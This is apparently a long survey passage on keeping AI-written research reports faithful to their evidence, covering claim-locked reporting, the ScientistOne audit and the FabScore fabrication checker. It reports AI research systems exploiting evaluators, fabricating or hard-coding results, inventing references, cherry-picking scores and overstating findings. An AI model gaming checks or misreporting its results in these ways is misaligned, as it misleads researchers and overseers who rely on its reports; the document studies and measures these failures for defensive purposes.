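| Claims | Each finding with its source, numbers, direction and strength | Connecting text | The model adds "a major advance" after the finding. |

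Five of the seven methods work at the text level. In the simplest, the model writes freely with a general instruction to stay close to the evidence. The other four add warnings against unsupported numbers and overstatement, a required structure, an instruction to ground the report in labelled blocks of evidence, or a second pass that corrects the draft.

At the slot level, the model selects values and claims for a template, and a program prints them. This resembles SymGen's symbolic references, except that SymGen requires the model to name a stored field. Here the model could apparently fill a slot with a value that the record doesn't contain, as the results on clinical trials show.

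### From 10,041 brain connections to 8

The study's main example comes from functional MRI, a brain scan that tracks activity over time. Researchers measure how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, and call each pair of regions a connection. After correction for the large number of tests, 10,041 connections differed significantly between an obesity group and a comparison group at a Chinese hospital. When the researchers added body mass index (BMI) to the analysis, only 8 remained. In a public dataset from the Human Connectome Project, the count fell from 550 to 0.

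The drop is less surprising than it looks, because the group labels were derived from BMI. The two variables carry much of the same information, so the analysis can hardly separate their effects. The result therefore doesn't show that obesity is unrelated to brain connections, and the study presents it as a stress test for reporting systems, not as a biological finding. But it does rule out the sentence "obesity has an independent effect on 10,041 connections", which a slot template could print with the correct number.

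Claim-locked reporting handles the example in five steps:

1. The *claim builder* creates an entry in a *claim ledger*, a structured list of findings. It does so only if every pointer in the entry leads to an existing stage of the analysis. This entry contains both counts, 10,041 and 8, and the fall of 99.9%.
2. The *risk auditor* attaches warning tags. Here it marks the circular relation between the groups and BMI.
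3. The *policy controller* sets the strongest wording that the tags allow. It can lower the permitted strength but never raise it. In this case it allows only cautious wording and forbids any mention of an independent obesity effect.
4. The *renderer* prints the numbers and the direction straight from the ledger. Because the two counts belong to one claim, it can't print the first as a finding of its own.
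5. The *writer*, a language model, receives the ledger and the forbidden phrases, and adds the connecting text.

For the running example, an entry might look like this:

```
claim:      new method compared with baseline
source:     six runs, commit 4f2a9c1
numbers:    0.818, 0.812, difference 0.006, standard error 0.011
direction:  no clear difference
strength:   cautious
forbidden:  better, outperforms, significant
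```

The renderer can't print the best seed's 0.834 as the mean because that number isn't in the entry. The entry also fixes the verdict, since the direction comes from the ledger and the policy controller has ruled out "significantly better".

A ledger can also record abandoned findings. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a research programme on the inner workings of AI models that stores each superseded claim next to its replacement. One measured asymmetry of +0.82 became −0.28 after a fairer comparison, and keeping the old entry is meant to stop anyone from reporting the first value as a finding in a later draft.

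### Agreement between repeated brain-imaging reports

The first experiment tested how much a report's numbers depend on chance. Two language models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote reports on the two brain-imaging datasets with different random seeds, producing 20 reports per method. The main score measures how closely the numbers agree between reports on the same results. The study calls this score J, which suggests a Jaccard index, the number of values two reports share divided by the number of distinct values across both. If one report gives 0.818 and 0.812 and another gives 0.834 and 0.812, they share one of three distinct values, so their agreement is 33%.

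| Method | Agreement | Strong sentences without a hedge, per report |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 2.95 |
| Explicit instructions | 26.0% | 1.95 |
| Required structure | 22.0% | 1.85 |
| Evidence blocks | 24.1% | 1.50 |
| Verifier after the draft | 15.2% | 2.75 |
| Slot template | 61.1% | 2.25 |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.75 |

The high score for claim-locked reporting is almost automatic, because a program prints the same ledger each time. The study therefore puts more weight on the method's 37.4-point lead over the slot template, which also uses a program to print its values. The 95% confidence interval for this lead, 15.1 to 59.7 points, excludes zero but is wide because each method produced only 20 reports.

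The verifier did worst. It rewrites a draft the model has already generated, and the rewriting adds more numbers. It also took longer. With DeepSeek as the writer, a verified report took 295 seconds, compared with 124 for the slot template and 77 for claim-locked reporting, which calls the language model only once.

A further test switched parts of the claim-locked system off. In one version, the claim builder chose the findings but the language model still typed the numbers. Set beside free writing and the slot template, these results come close to separating the two steps:

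| | The model types the numbers | A program prints the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the findings | 32.3% | 61.1% |
| The claim builder chooses the findings | 85.0% | 98.0% |

Agreement was higher when the model typed the numbers from a fixed list of findings than when a template printed the numbers but the model chose the contents. The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fixing the findings, but it supports the study's argument that content selection is a separate problem. The risk auditor and policy controller raised agreement only from 98.0% to 98.5% and mainly affected wording.

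The experiment provides less evidence about whether the numbers were right. An automatic check found no unsupported numbers from either the slot template or claim-locked reporting, but it accepts any value within 5% of one in the record. A report could have given any number of connections from 9,539 to 10,543 without being flagged.

### Directions and invented results in clinical trials

The second experiment used *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 12,616 questions about 3,346 published clinical trial articles. Each question names a treatment, something to compare it with, and an outcome. Doctors recorded whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. *Provenance Before Prose* used only the questions answered with an increase or a decrease, and produced 800 short reports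 per method.

| | Free writing | Slot template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of numbers between runs | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Inverted directions, of reports with a clear direction | 14 of 117 (12.0%) | 17 of 119 (14.3%) | 0 of 116 (0%) |
| Raw number flags, per report | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Reports with an invented statistical result | 47 (5.9%) | 20 (2.5%) | 0 |
| FActScore, from 0 to 1 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.552 |

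Claim-locked reporting again beat the slot template, by 20.5 points (interval 17.8 to 23.1), but the slot template was a weak competitor here. A model that only had to follow a required structure reached 90.0%, probably because such short reports contain few numbers that could vary. Claim-locked reporting led this model, the best of the other methods, by 10 points, about half its lead over the slot template.

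For the direction test, a reviewer who didn't know which method had produced each report read 120 reports per method on 30 trials. The rates exclude a few reports that stated no clear direction. A second reviewer labelled 50 of the reports and agreed on 49. The slot template's rate of inverted directions was 14.3%, but it had only three more such reports than free writing, which is no real evidence that it is worse. Still, printing values by program gave no visible protection against inverted directions. Grounding the report in evidence blocks had the lowest rate among the other methods, 5.6%, but 12 of its 120 reports left the direction unclear.

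Claim-locked reporting made no errors in 116 reports, but its ledger already contains the direction that the reviewer used as the correct answer, and the renderer prints it. The result confirms that the locked direction survives the writing stage, which is the method's purpose. It does not measure how well the system would work out a direction from an article. Even for the writing stage, the true error rate could be about 3%, or possibly higher because the reports cover only 30 trials.

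Other methods score better than claim-locked reporting on two of the automatic measures. The first is the raw number flag, which marks any number that the check can't match to the evidence. Claim-locked reports had 181 flags, about twice the slot template's 89. The researchers inspected the flagged numbers from three methods by hand. In the claim-locked reports, one flag was a parsing mistake and the other 180 marked harmless numbers, such as trial details outside the evidence the check used. In the slot template's reports, 20 of the flags marked statistical results that were absent from the record.

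This explanation is convincing but incomplete. The template leaves less room for incidental numbers, so the check flags fewer of them, but the model can still put an invented value into a slot. A template that accepted only references to stored fields would probably have blocked those 20 invented values, so they are evidence against slots that accept any value more than against slots in general. The inspection also covered only numbers that the automatic check had flagged, so both would have missed an invented value within 5% of a real one.

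The second contrary result is the lowest FActScore of all seven methods, 0.552 on the 30-trial sample. *FActScore* (2023) introduced this measure, which breaks a text into small factual statements and calculates the share that a chosen source supports. The researchers argue that the measure, as they applied it, rewards similar wording and misses statistical relations. They give an example of each kind of error:

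- The drug-trial report with the inverted direction received a perfect 1.00, because its numbers appear in the evidence.
- A claim-locked report on an increase from 2.77 to 5.76 received 0.00, because it conveyed the increase through the two numbers and not in words that match the evidence.

These cases show that FActScore is a poor test of direction, but two examples can't explain a gap of about 0.3. The harmless trial details behind the 180 flags may account for part of it, since a statement can be true but have no support in the passage FActScore checks it against. The gap may also partly reflect a real weakness of style, because a reader who sees "2.77" and "5.76" without the word "increased" has to work out the finding. Claim-locked reporting had the highest SelfCheckGPT score, 0.974, but SelfCheckGPT measures consistency between repeated outputs, so the result adds little to the agreement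 test.

### Limits on the strength of wording

Language models overstate findings often enough to make a limit on wording useful. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the conclusions in AI-written research reports with the documents they cite. For each of seven systems on each of four sets of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A language model did the scoring. The reports summarised documents rather than new experiments, so the rates may differ for research papers.

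In the brain-imaging experiment, *Provenance Before Prose* counted sentences that contain a word such as "robust", "causal" or "conclusive" without a hedge such as "may". With the claim builder and renderer alone, a report had 1.40 such sentences on average. The risk auditor and policy controller reduced this to 0.75. A word count is a crude measure, and it favours a system that gives its writer a list of forbidden phrases. Four reviewers who didn't know the methods therefore read matched excerpts and counted violations themselves:

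| Violations per report, mean of four reviewers | Free writing | Slot template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong language without a hedge | 2.55 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| Unsupported content | 1.65 | 2.33 | 0.53 |

All four reviewers ranked claim-locked reporting best on both counts, but they belonged to the research team, so this is weaker evidence than an outside audit. The slot template had more unsupported content than free writing, so printing the values correctly evidently didn't prevent unsupported statements in the text around them.

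The system still doesn't guarantee that the limits hold, so the figures for strong language in the last column are not all zero. The renderer controls the locked findings, but the writer only receives the forbidden phrases as part of its input and can still use them in the connecting text. A script could reject drafts that contain a forbidden phrase, much as the digit check in the MLflow pipeline rejects typed numbers. It would catch "outperforms" but miss a paraphrase such as "leaves the baseline behind".

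Connecting text can also weaken a correct statement. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six AI systems whether certain research questions were still open. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, so the right answer was generally yes. The systems called 92% of the questions open when they had to answer yes or no, but their ordinary answers made this clear for only 52%, even though they had the same papers to read in both cases. Telling them to state their judgment first raised that share to 63%. The opening sentence was usually right, but the discussion after it made the question sound partly answered.

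Zyskind then built the whole answer from a template that combined the system's yes-or-no judgment with its separate checks of the cited papers, and no model wrote any further text. The share of clear answers rose to 92%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using papers it had found itself, the share rose from 8% to 95%. This is good evidence that a program can preserve a conclusion that a model would blur, and it suggests that a claim-locked report is safest when the writer adds little.

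Zyskind's systems were also too cautious about a conclusion they had reached, the opposite error from that of Singha Roy and colleagues' systems. A policy controller that can only lower the permitted strength of a claim cannot prevent this. Even if the new method had beaten the baseline by ten standard errors, a writer could still call the result "suggestive". The ledger would need to set a minimum strength as well as a maximum.

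### Errors that enter before the ledger

Agreement between runs shows that a report is stable, not that it is correct. If the claim builder records the best seed's result as the mean, every report repeats the error and agreement is still 100%. *Provenance Before Prose* acknowledges that a report can be reproducibly wrong, and that errors in data preparation, statistical models or the choice of covariates pass into the text unchanged.

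In the trial experiment, for example, even the doctors' labels for the directions contain some errors. When a third doctor checked the answers, DeYoung and colleagues found that 94.0% of those from the doctors who wrote the questions were correct, compared with 90.0% of those from the doctors who answered them afterwards.

A system for new trials would have to extract the direction from each article, probably with a language model. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, tested this step on 1,218 questions from the same dataset. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model not specially trained for the task, chose the correct label out of three in 87.5% of cases. A smaller model that Li trained for the task reached 92.7%. If a claim builder relied on these models, about 13% of its entries would have the wrong label with the first and about 7% with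 the second, and the renderer would print those labels unchanged.

Li also swapped the treatment and the comparison in each question, which should turn an increase into a decrease. The trained model reversed only 67% of its answers that gave a direction. A ledger entry that states the comparison in the opposite order from the article would therefore be at particular risk of being misjudged. Li's model attaches a probability to each answer, and only 2.6% of the answers were wrong among the 80% with the highest probabilities. A person could check the remaining 20% before the entries become final.

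The study also excludes null results, which is a larger gap. In the full dataset, 5,623 of the 12,616 questions (45%) are labeled "no significant difference", the most common answer. The study therefore provides no evidence on the findings that writers may be most tempted to overstate. According to the study, such findings need a neutral ledger entry that forbids any suggestion of a benefit. The comparison in the running example would need one too, since its result fits neither "increased" nor "decreased".

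For each new field, someone also has to define the types of claim, list the entities that a report may mention, write the risk tags and decide which patterns to search for. The tag for circular groups exists because the researchers knew about that danger in brain imaging. In machine learning, an equivalent tag might mark a result whose test data overlap with the training data, but the auditor can attach it only if someone has thought of the problem and written a test for it. In the brain-imaging ledger, the labels for how well earlier literature supports a claim came partly from a language model. The researchers froze these labels before the writing began, which makes them consistent but doesn't validate them.

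### Who chooses the findings

Claim-locked reporting moves the choice of findings from the writing model to whoever writes the claim builder. Others can read and rerun the builder, whereas a model's choice can change with the random seed. But the builder's author can still favor flattering results, because the method doesn't require anyone to fix the findings before the results exist. If the builder had created separate entries for the two brain-imaging counts and kept only the first, every report would have presented 10,041 differences without the adjustment.

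In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) tested whether language models build more similar programs from a psychological theory when its statements appear as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan with outside timestamps before random assignment. The plan included the criteria for success and the exact sentence to publish if the results failed to meet them.

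The results failed 89 of 108 checks, so the paper had to report that the hypothesis was not supported. One measure would have made a more attractive headline because it improved by 0.517 in one of two planned analyses, far above the required 0.15, with a p-value of 0.001. But it improved by only 0.069 in the other analysis, and the plan required both to pass. Panossian reports this exception in detail but does not change the conclusion.

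A team could apply the same rule to a ledger by registering the claim builder's code and the list of runs before the first run. If the team later found a bug, it could still change the builder, but readers could compare the two versions and see which findings the change had added or removed.

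## Evidence chains and an audit in one study: ScientistOne

Claim-locked reporting starts from a finished record of results. ScientistOne, a research system from Google Cloud AI Research that Google also calls Science One Framework, applies a similar idea to the whole paper, including its references and method description. In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) call the underlying standard *Chain-of-Evidence*. Every claim must have a recorded link to a source (completeness), and the source must support the claim (correctness). The source of a reported score is a line in the experiment log, and the source of a method description is the code that ran.

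Earlier systems also tied claims to stored evidence. data-to-paper linked its numbers to output files in 2024, and *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a system that checks claims against files stored in MLflow. But Meng and colleagues also audited papers from ScientistOne and four other systems, using the same tasks and language model for all five. This audit is the closest available comparison of a pipeline with built-in traceability with pipelines that lack it.

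### From the evaluator to the manuscript

ScientistOne's *Problem Investigator* first reads the literature. It starts from two to four papers, follows their citations through the academic database Semantic Scholar, and reads up to 100 papers in full. Every reference in the final paper comes from a database result, so the writing model does not need to recall any from memory.

A score then passes through six steps:

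1. In the *Discovery Engine*, language models write candidate programs, and an evaluator that belongs to the task scores them. The engine keeps the evaluator's raw output in a read-only record.
2. The agent that writes the programs also keeps an experiment log, and another agent turns the stored files into a technical report.
3. A selector discards programs that appear to break the task's rules and takes the highest-scoring one that remains.
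4. A language model outlines the paper and attaches an evidence tag to each factual claim.
5. A program checks the tags. The paper's main score has to match the selected program's score, and every file that a tag names has to exist. If too few claims have support, the system abandons the paper.
6. Language models write the LaTeX section by section and tag every sentence that contains a number. A *Claim Verifier* compares each number with the log line in its tag. A further pass rewrites or deletes the sentences that fail, then removes all tags from the finished text.

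A language model therefore types every number and, apart from the main score, chooses which results to report. Meng and Pfister describe the evidence chains as built in by construction, which is fair for the references, but the numbers are checked only after the model has typed them, as in data-to-paper.

The check is also much looser than data-to-paper's. Suppose the log for the running example contains these lines:

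```
38  new method  seed 1  0.821
39  new method  seed 2  0.799
40  new method  seed 3  0.834
41  new method  mean    0.818
```

The model writes "a mean accuracy of 0.818" with the tag `{source: "experimental_log.md:41"}`. The Claim Verifier accepts any number within 5% of the logged value, and it also searches the three lines above and below the tagged one. The copying error 0.881 fails. The best seed's 0.834, reported as the mean, passes because it is only 2% too high and also appears on the line above. The invented 0.815 for an ablation that nobody ran would also pass the numerical check if the model tagged it with line 41.

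The main score is better protected because a program in step 5 selects the value it must equal. The read-only record protects the evaluator's output, but the tags point to the experiment log, which is a weaker point because an agent apparently writes at least part of it.

In ScientistOne's 15 audited papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched their log lines. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found at most four real mismatches. Most of the others were numbers that weren't results, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". The tags therefore usually lead to a similar number, but the audit doesn't show how often it is the right one, since a tag pointing to the wrong log line still counts as a match if the value there is within 5%.

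### Four checks on a finished paper

The audit needs only the paper, its code and its bibliography, so it can treat all systems alike.

*Score verification* tests whether the paper's main result can be reproduced. A language model finds the score in the paper, and the task's evaluator scores the submitted code five times. The reported score passes if it lies within 1% of the average, or within three standard deviations if the evaluator is noisier than that. The check covers only one number per paper and can miss small errors. In the running example, the stale 0.818 would pass after the bug fix because it is just under 1% above the new mean of 0.810.

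*Specification violation* concerns whether the measurement is valid. A language model reads the code five times and votes each time on whether it solves the task or exploits the evaluator. A paper fails if at least three votes find that its code exploits the evaluator.

*Reference verification* looks up each bibliography entry in academic databases. This establishes that the cited paper exists but doesn't check whether it supports the sentence citing it.

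For *method-code alignment*, language models compare the method section with the code and vote on whether they describe the same algorithm.

Human reviewers examined every failure flagged by the first three checks and removed false alarms, but they examined only a sample of the method-code alignment failures. They did not search systematically for failures that the checks had missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

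### The comparison

The tasks come from ADRS, a benchmark of computer-systems problems in which each program receives a single score. In Cloudcast, the program must find cheap routes for sending data between cloud providers. In Prism, it must place several language models well on shared GPUs, and in EPLB, it must distribute one large model's work evenly. In LLM-SQL, it reorders a table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation, and in TXN, it schedules database transactions.

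Each of the five systems attempted each task three times, producing 15 papers per system and 75 in total. All used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two systems new here are DeepScientist, a single agent with separate skills for coding and writing, and AI-Researcher, a team of specialised agents. Score verification covers only 12 papers per system because it excludes EPLB, whose score depends partly on hardware speed.

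| System | Score reappears | Breaks the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (20.9%) | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9.5%) | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (1.5%) | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

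ScientistOne had or tied for the best result on every check. Meng and colleagues advise against comparing AI Scientist v2 with the others on rule-breaking and method-code alignment, because its submitted files contain experiment code as well as the solution. They had also inserted the evaluator into AI Scientist v2's starting code, and in ten runs the system used the evaluator to tune its own programs.

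A failed score check does not always mean the reported number is false. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs depended on helper files that were missing when the evaluator ran them alone, so their results may have been real but impossible to reproduce from the submitted file. Errors also don't always make the system look better. In one Prism paper, AutoResearchClaw reported 12.74 although its code scores 26.24.

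In other cases, the reported result is clearly false. An AutoResearchClaw paper on LLM-SQL reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment did calculate that number, but as an internal measure. DeepScientist's single failure was a paper that presented a cost of 1035.1, the worst result in the comparison, as the best by claiming that higher was better.

### A score from the wrong program

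One of AI Scientist v2's Prism papers shows how a real result can lose its connection to the code:

1. The system worked through four stages, from first attempts to ablations. The program selected as its solution scored 22.79.
2. In the ablation stage, the system switched off one component, a particular way of initialising the search. This variant scored 25.39.
3. The system saved the result in a summary file for the ablations.
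4. The writing model received the summaries of all four stages in one prompt. It typed 25.39 as the paper's result.
5. The audit compared 25.39 with the selected program's score and found the mismatch. Human reviewers then traced the number to the ablation summary.

The chain broke in step 4 because nothing linked the score in the text to the program the paper presented. The human-designed solution scores 21.89, so the error inflated the improvement from 0.90 to 3.50. ScientistOne's check of the main score would have caught this, since 25.39 doesn't equal the selected program's score. Checking only that some run had produced 25.39 would have missed it.

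Meng and colleagues count this among four cases of cherry-picking by AI Scientist v2. In one case, however, the paper reported a score 4.7% lower than the selected program's. Confusion over four sets of results would explain that case better than a search for the highest number.

AI Scientist v2 normally asks a language model to choose its best program. Meng and colleagues added a rule that selects the program with the highest score from all four stages, and found that in all 15 runs it selected a different algorithm from the one in the generated paper. They didn't regenerate the papers. For this Prism run, their rule should have selected the 25.39 variant or something better, so the 22.79 apparently comes from another selection. They still consider the score check valid for AI Scientist v2, but its result of 5 out of 12 may partly reflect their adaptation.

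### Failures that the evidence chain doesn't stop

ScientistOne's record of no rule violations depends on how the judges voted. In LLM-SQL, a program can raise its score by moving values between columns, which ruins the table. The evaluator counts rows and characters but doesn't check that each value is still in its column. AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne each submitted a program that did this. Only AI-Researcher's drew objections from a majority of the five judges. Two judges objected to DeepScientist's and one to ScientistOne's, so neither is counted in the results table. If all three counted, each system would have one violation.

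The judges were also inconsistent across checks. They cleared all 15 AutoResearchClaw papers in the vote on rule-breaking, but when checking method-code alignment, they found code designed to inflate a metric in three of them.

More searching made such exploits more common in ScientistOne. On LLM-SQL, the auditor flagged almost none of the search results for gaming the metric when ScientistOne could test 100 program versions, about 50% when it could test 200, and about 70% when it could test 500. ScientistOne's selector removes the exploits it detects, but any it misses would enter the paper with a complete evidence chain.

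Only one ScientistOne paper failed on method-code alignment. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and Pfister mention this phrase only as an example of what the other systems did. One of those systems, AI-Researcher, did make a similar claim.

An automated reviewer accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and no more than 2 from any other system. The rejected papers often contained exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which the Claim Verifier doesn't reliably catch. The three papers on EPLB scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. The systems had similar clarity scores, with AI Scientist v2 and DeepScientist at 3.1 out of 4 and ScientistOne at 3.0, so clear writing is not a reliable sign of traceable results.

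### Task performance

The extra checks don't seem to have cost ScientistOne much performance. These are the best scores from three runs, recalculated with the official evaluator:

| Task | Better if | Human | ScientistOne | Best other audited system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | higher | 21.89 | 26.26 | 26.26 (three systems) |
| Cloudcast | lower | 626.24 | 618.08 | 620.09 (DeepScientist) |
| EPLB | higher | 0.1265 | 0.1459 | 0.1449 (AI-Researcher) |
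| LLM-SQL | higher | 0.6920 | 0.7222 | 0.7320 (AI Scientist v2) |
| TXN | higher | 2,724.8 | 3,906 | 4,311 (AI-Researcher) |

ScientistOne beat the human solution on all five tasks. In Meng and colleagues' own scores, three of the other four systems did worse than the human solution on Cloudcast, and AutoResearchClaw also did worse on LLM-SQL. These results contradict their claim that every system beat the human solution on all five tasks. ScientistOne's lead on EPLB is small for a score that varies with the hardware.

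Meng and colleagues also ran ScientistOne on five tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle machine learning competitions. It earned two gold and two silver medals. The official rules allow one submission, but the agent could request its score on the test data up to 16 times. It used some of those requests to choose its best models, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

### How much the comparison isolates

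All the systems use Gemini 3.1 Pro, which removes an important difference between them, but they still differ in how they search for solutions, read the literature and write. None of the four competitors is a copy of ScientistOne without evidence tags or the Claim Verifier, so the results can't show how much either contributes. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research system that can restrict a conclusion to the complete system under study when the evidence is weak or incomplete. Conclusions from this comparison should likewise apply only to ScientistOne as a whole.

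The competitors also don't all lack traceability. AutoResearchClaw has its own register of permitted numbers, at least in the version its developers described a month after the release that Meng and colleagues tested.

ScientistOne and AI Scientist v2 both retrieve references from a database, and neither invented any. DeepScientist had instructions to do the same but didn't use its search tools in any of the 15 runs, and a fifth of its references don't exist. Retrieval is enough to explain this difference, without the rest of the evidence chain. AutoResearchClaw's three false references were copies of one wrong title in a list that came with the software.

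The evidence for scores is weaker. ScientistOne passed all 12 checks, but DeepScientist passed 11 of 12 without ScientistOne's evidence tags. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between ScientistOne and AI-Researcher about one time in five. With only 12 checks, ScientistOne's true pass rate could be as low as 74%. The gaps with AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist v2 are larger, but missing files and the adaptation account for some of those systems' failures.

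Meng and colleagues had to modify or add 16 source files for AI Scientist v2 and 19 for AI-Researcher. They gave the other systems generous time limits and reran them only after crashes, but they acknowledge that the systems' original developers might have got better results.

ScientistOne's developers also designed the audit, and they built both around the same standard. ScientistOne's literature module prevents invented references, its selector removes rule-breaking programs, and its Claim Verifier compares the method section with the code, each of which corresponds to one of the audit's four checks. The other developers couldn't prepare for the audit in this way. This matters most for method-code alignment, which depends on the judge model and its instructions, and least for the score and reference checks, because rerunning code and searching a database leave little room for judgement.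 In another version of the study's abstract, which covers 60 papers from four systems, only 7 of ScientistOne's 15 papers pass the alignment check, and no competitor has more than 2 that pass. The ranking is the same, but ScientistOne's rate doubled between the two versions, so the papers or the check must have changed.

Outsiders can repeat part of the audit, because Meng and colleagues have published 21 of ScientistOne's papers with the code of their solutions. This is useful because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), only 38% of 24 systems release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. But as of June 2026 Meng and colleagues had not released ScientistOne itself, so nobody else could run it with the Claim Verifier switched off.

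## Rerunning the code and reading the execution trace: FabScore and the tests of two AI research systems

The ScientistOne audit reran one headline score per paper, whereas FabScore is designed to check every reported result by reading the code and, where necessary, running it. In *FabScore*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to 144 AI-generated papers and classed 21.2% of the results as fabricated. They use "fabrication" for any contradiction between a paper and its code or output, including those caused by honest bugs, so the figure is not a rate of fraud. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how two AI research systems arrive at their results by giving them controlled tasks and tracking their choices of data, metrics and runs.

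### How FabScore reaches a verdict

FabScore relies on a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands. It works in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** The agent lists the numbers in the tables, the figures, and the numerical results in the text of the results section. In that text it skips settings such as the batch size and any statement without a number.
2. **Static analysis.** The agent reads the paper, the code and any stored results without running anything. It settles the claims it can and marks others for execution.
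3. **Execution.** A separate session handles each marked claim. The agent runs the smallest command that could settle it and compares the output with the paper.
4. **Verdict.** Each claim receives one of six labels.

| Verdict | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code, stored results or a new run support the claim. | The stored seeds have a mean of 0.818. |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper. | The paper names a public test set, but the code generates its own items. |
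| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper or calculates a metric wrongly. | The script writes 0.834 without an evaluation. |
| Result fabrication | The code fits the paper, but the number doesn't match its output. | The paper has 0.881 where the output has 0.818. |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide. | A file contains 0.818, but the script behind it is missing. |
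| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code or output. | The paper gives 0.815 for an ablation that has no script. |

If several kinds of fabrication apply, the claim gets the label for the earliest stage, in the order data, experiment, result.

The last row matters for AI research systems because FabScore calls a claim fabricated only if visible code or output contradicts it. If a writing agent makes up an ablation and there is no code for it, FabScore counts the claim as unverifiable. This is fair to authors whose files are missing for innocent reasons, but it leaves some invented values out of the fabrication rate. A team can also lower its rate by releasing less code.

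When a data file or an intermediate result is missing, the agent must first try to regenerate it with the paper's own scripts. If that fails, the claim is usually marked "insufficient evidence". Chen and colleagues, who ran everything on a server with one GPU, also cite long running times as one reason many claims remain unverifiable. In the running example, a full check would mean repeating six two-day training runs.

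The agent can skip such reruns by accepting stored results that match the exact claim. A claim can therefore be "verified" without a rerun, and a convincingly edited stored value could pass.

The published instructions set no tolerance for random variation and don't call for repeated runs, so if a rerun gives 0.815 where the paper has 0.818, the agent has to judge whether the two agree. This probably had little effect on the results, because only about 21 of the 206 result fabrications are based on a rerun that gave a different number. About 177 conflict with files the original system had already stored.

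### What 98.6% precision leaves out

Six AI researchers checked FabScore's accusations on 30 papers. Two of them examined each one and then agreed on a verdict. Chen and colleagues tried two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as fabricated | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the reviewers | 142 (98.6%) | 270 (80.1%) |
| Confirmed, with the right type | 119 | 249 |

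Codex often flagged fabrication where the reviewers found too little evidence to decide. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they considered false accusations the more serious problem.

The 98.6% is the share of accusations that were right. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many fabrications the tool missed, because a complete manual search would take too long, but their comparison of Codex and Claude Code suggests the number is large. On the same 30 papers, Codex found 270 confirmed fabrications and Claude Code found 142. If both agents divided the papers into similar claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 and found at most 53% of the total. This is only a rough bound because each agent extracts its own list of claims, but it suggests that 21.2% is too low.

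The precision may also be slightly flattering, since the reviewers saw FabScore's verdict and explanation while they judged each claim.

### Results for the 144 papers

The papers come from three automated systems and one conference. AI Scientist is the 2024 predecessor of AI Scientist v2 and starts from code that humans supply. MLR-Agent (2025) works without such code, and FARS (2026) uses several cooperating agents. Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers whose primary author was an AI system, though humans also took part in the work.

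| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
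| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | |

Of the 54 conference submissions, 38 (70.4%) contained at least one fabrication. Chen and colleagues took every accepted paper with code and added an equal number of rejected ones, so this isn't the rate for the whole conference.

In the accepted papers, 11.7% of claims were fabricated, but that rate is misleadingly low because more than two thirds of the claims couldn't be checked. Among the claims FabScore could check, 37% were fabricated, compared with 64% in the rejected papers.

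FARS did far better than the other systems. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because of its newer models and more elaborate design, which is plausible but untested. FARS's developers also treat fabrication as a risk, and according to *FARS* (2026), they paired expert reviews of its papers with a check against each paper's source files. The older systems' rates are weak evidence about current models, and one newer system can't show a general improvement.

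Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 206 were result fabrications, where the paper's number differed from the output of suitable code. A renderer would prevent most of these, but the other 1,273 (86%) came from the data or the experiment. In 45% of the experiment fabrications, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment, and in 24% a formula or metric was wrong. Among the data fabrications, 65% used mock data where the paper described real data.

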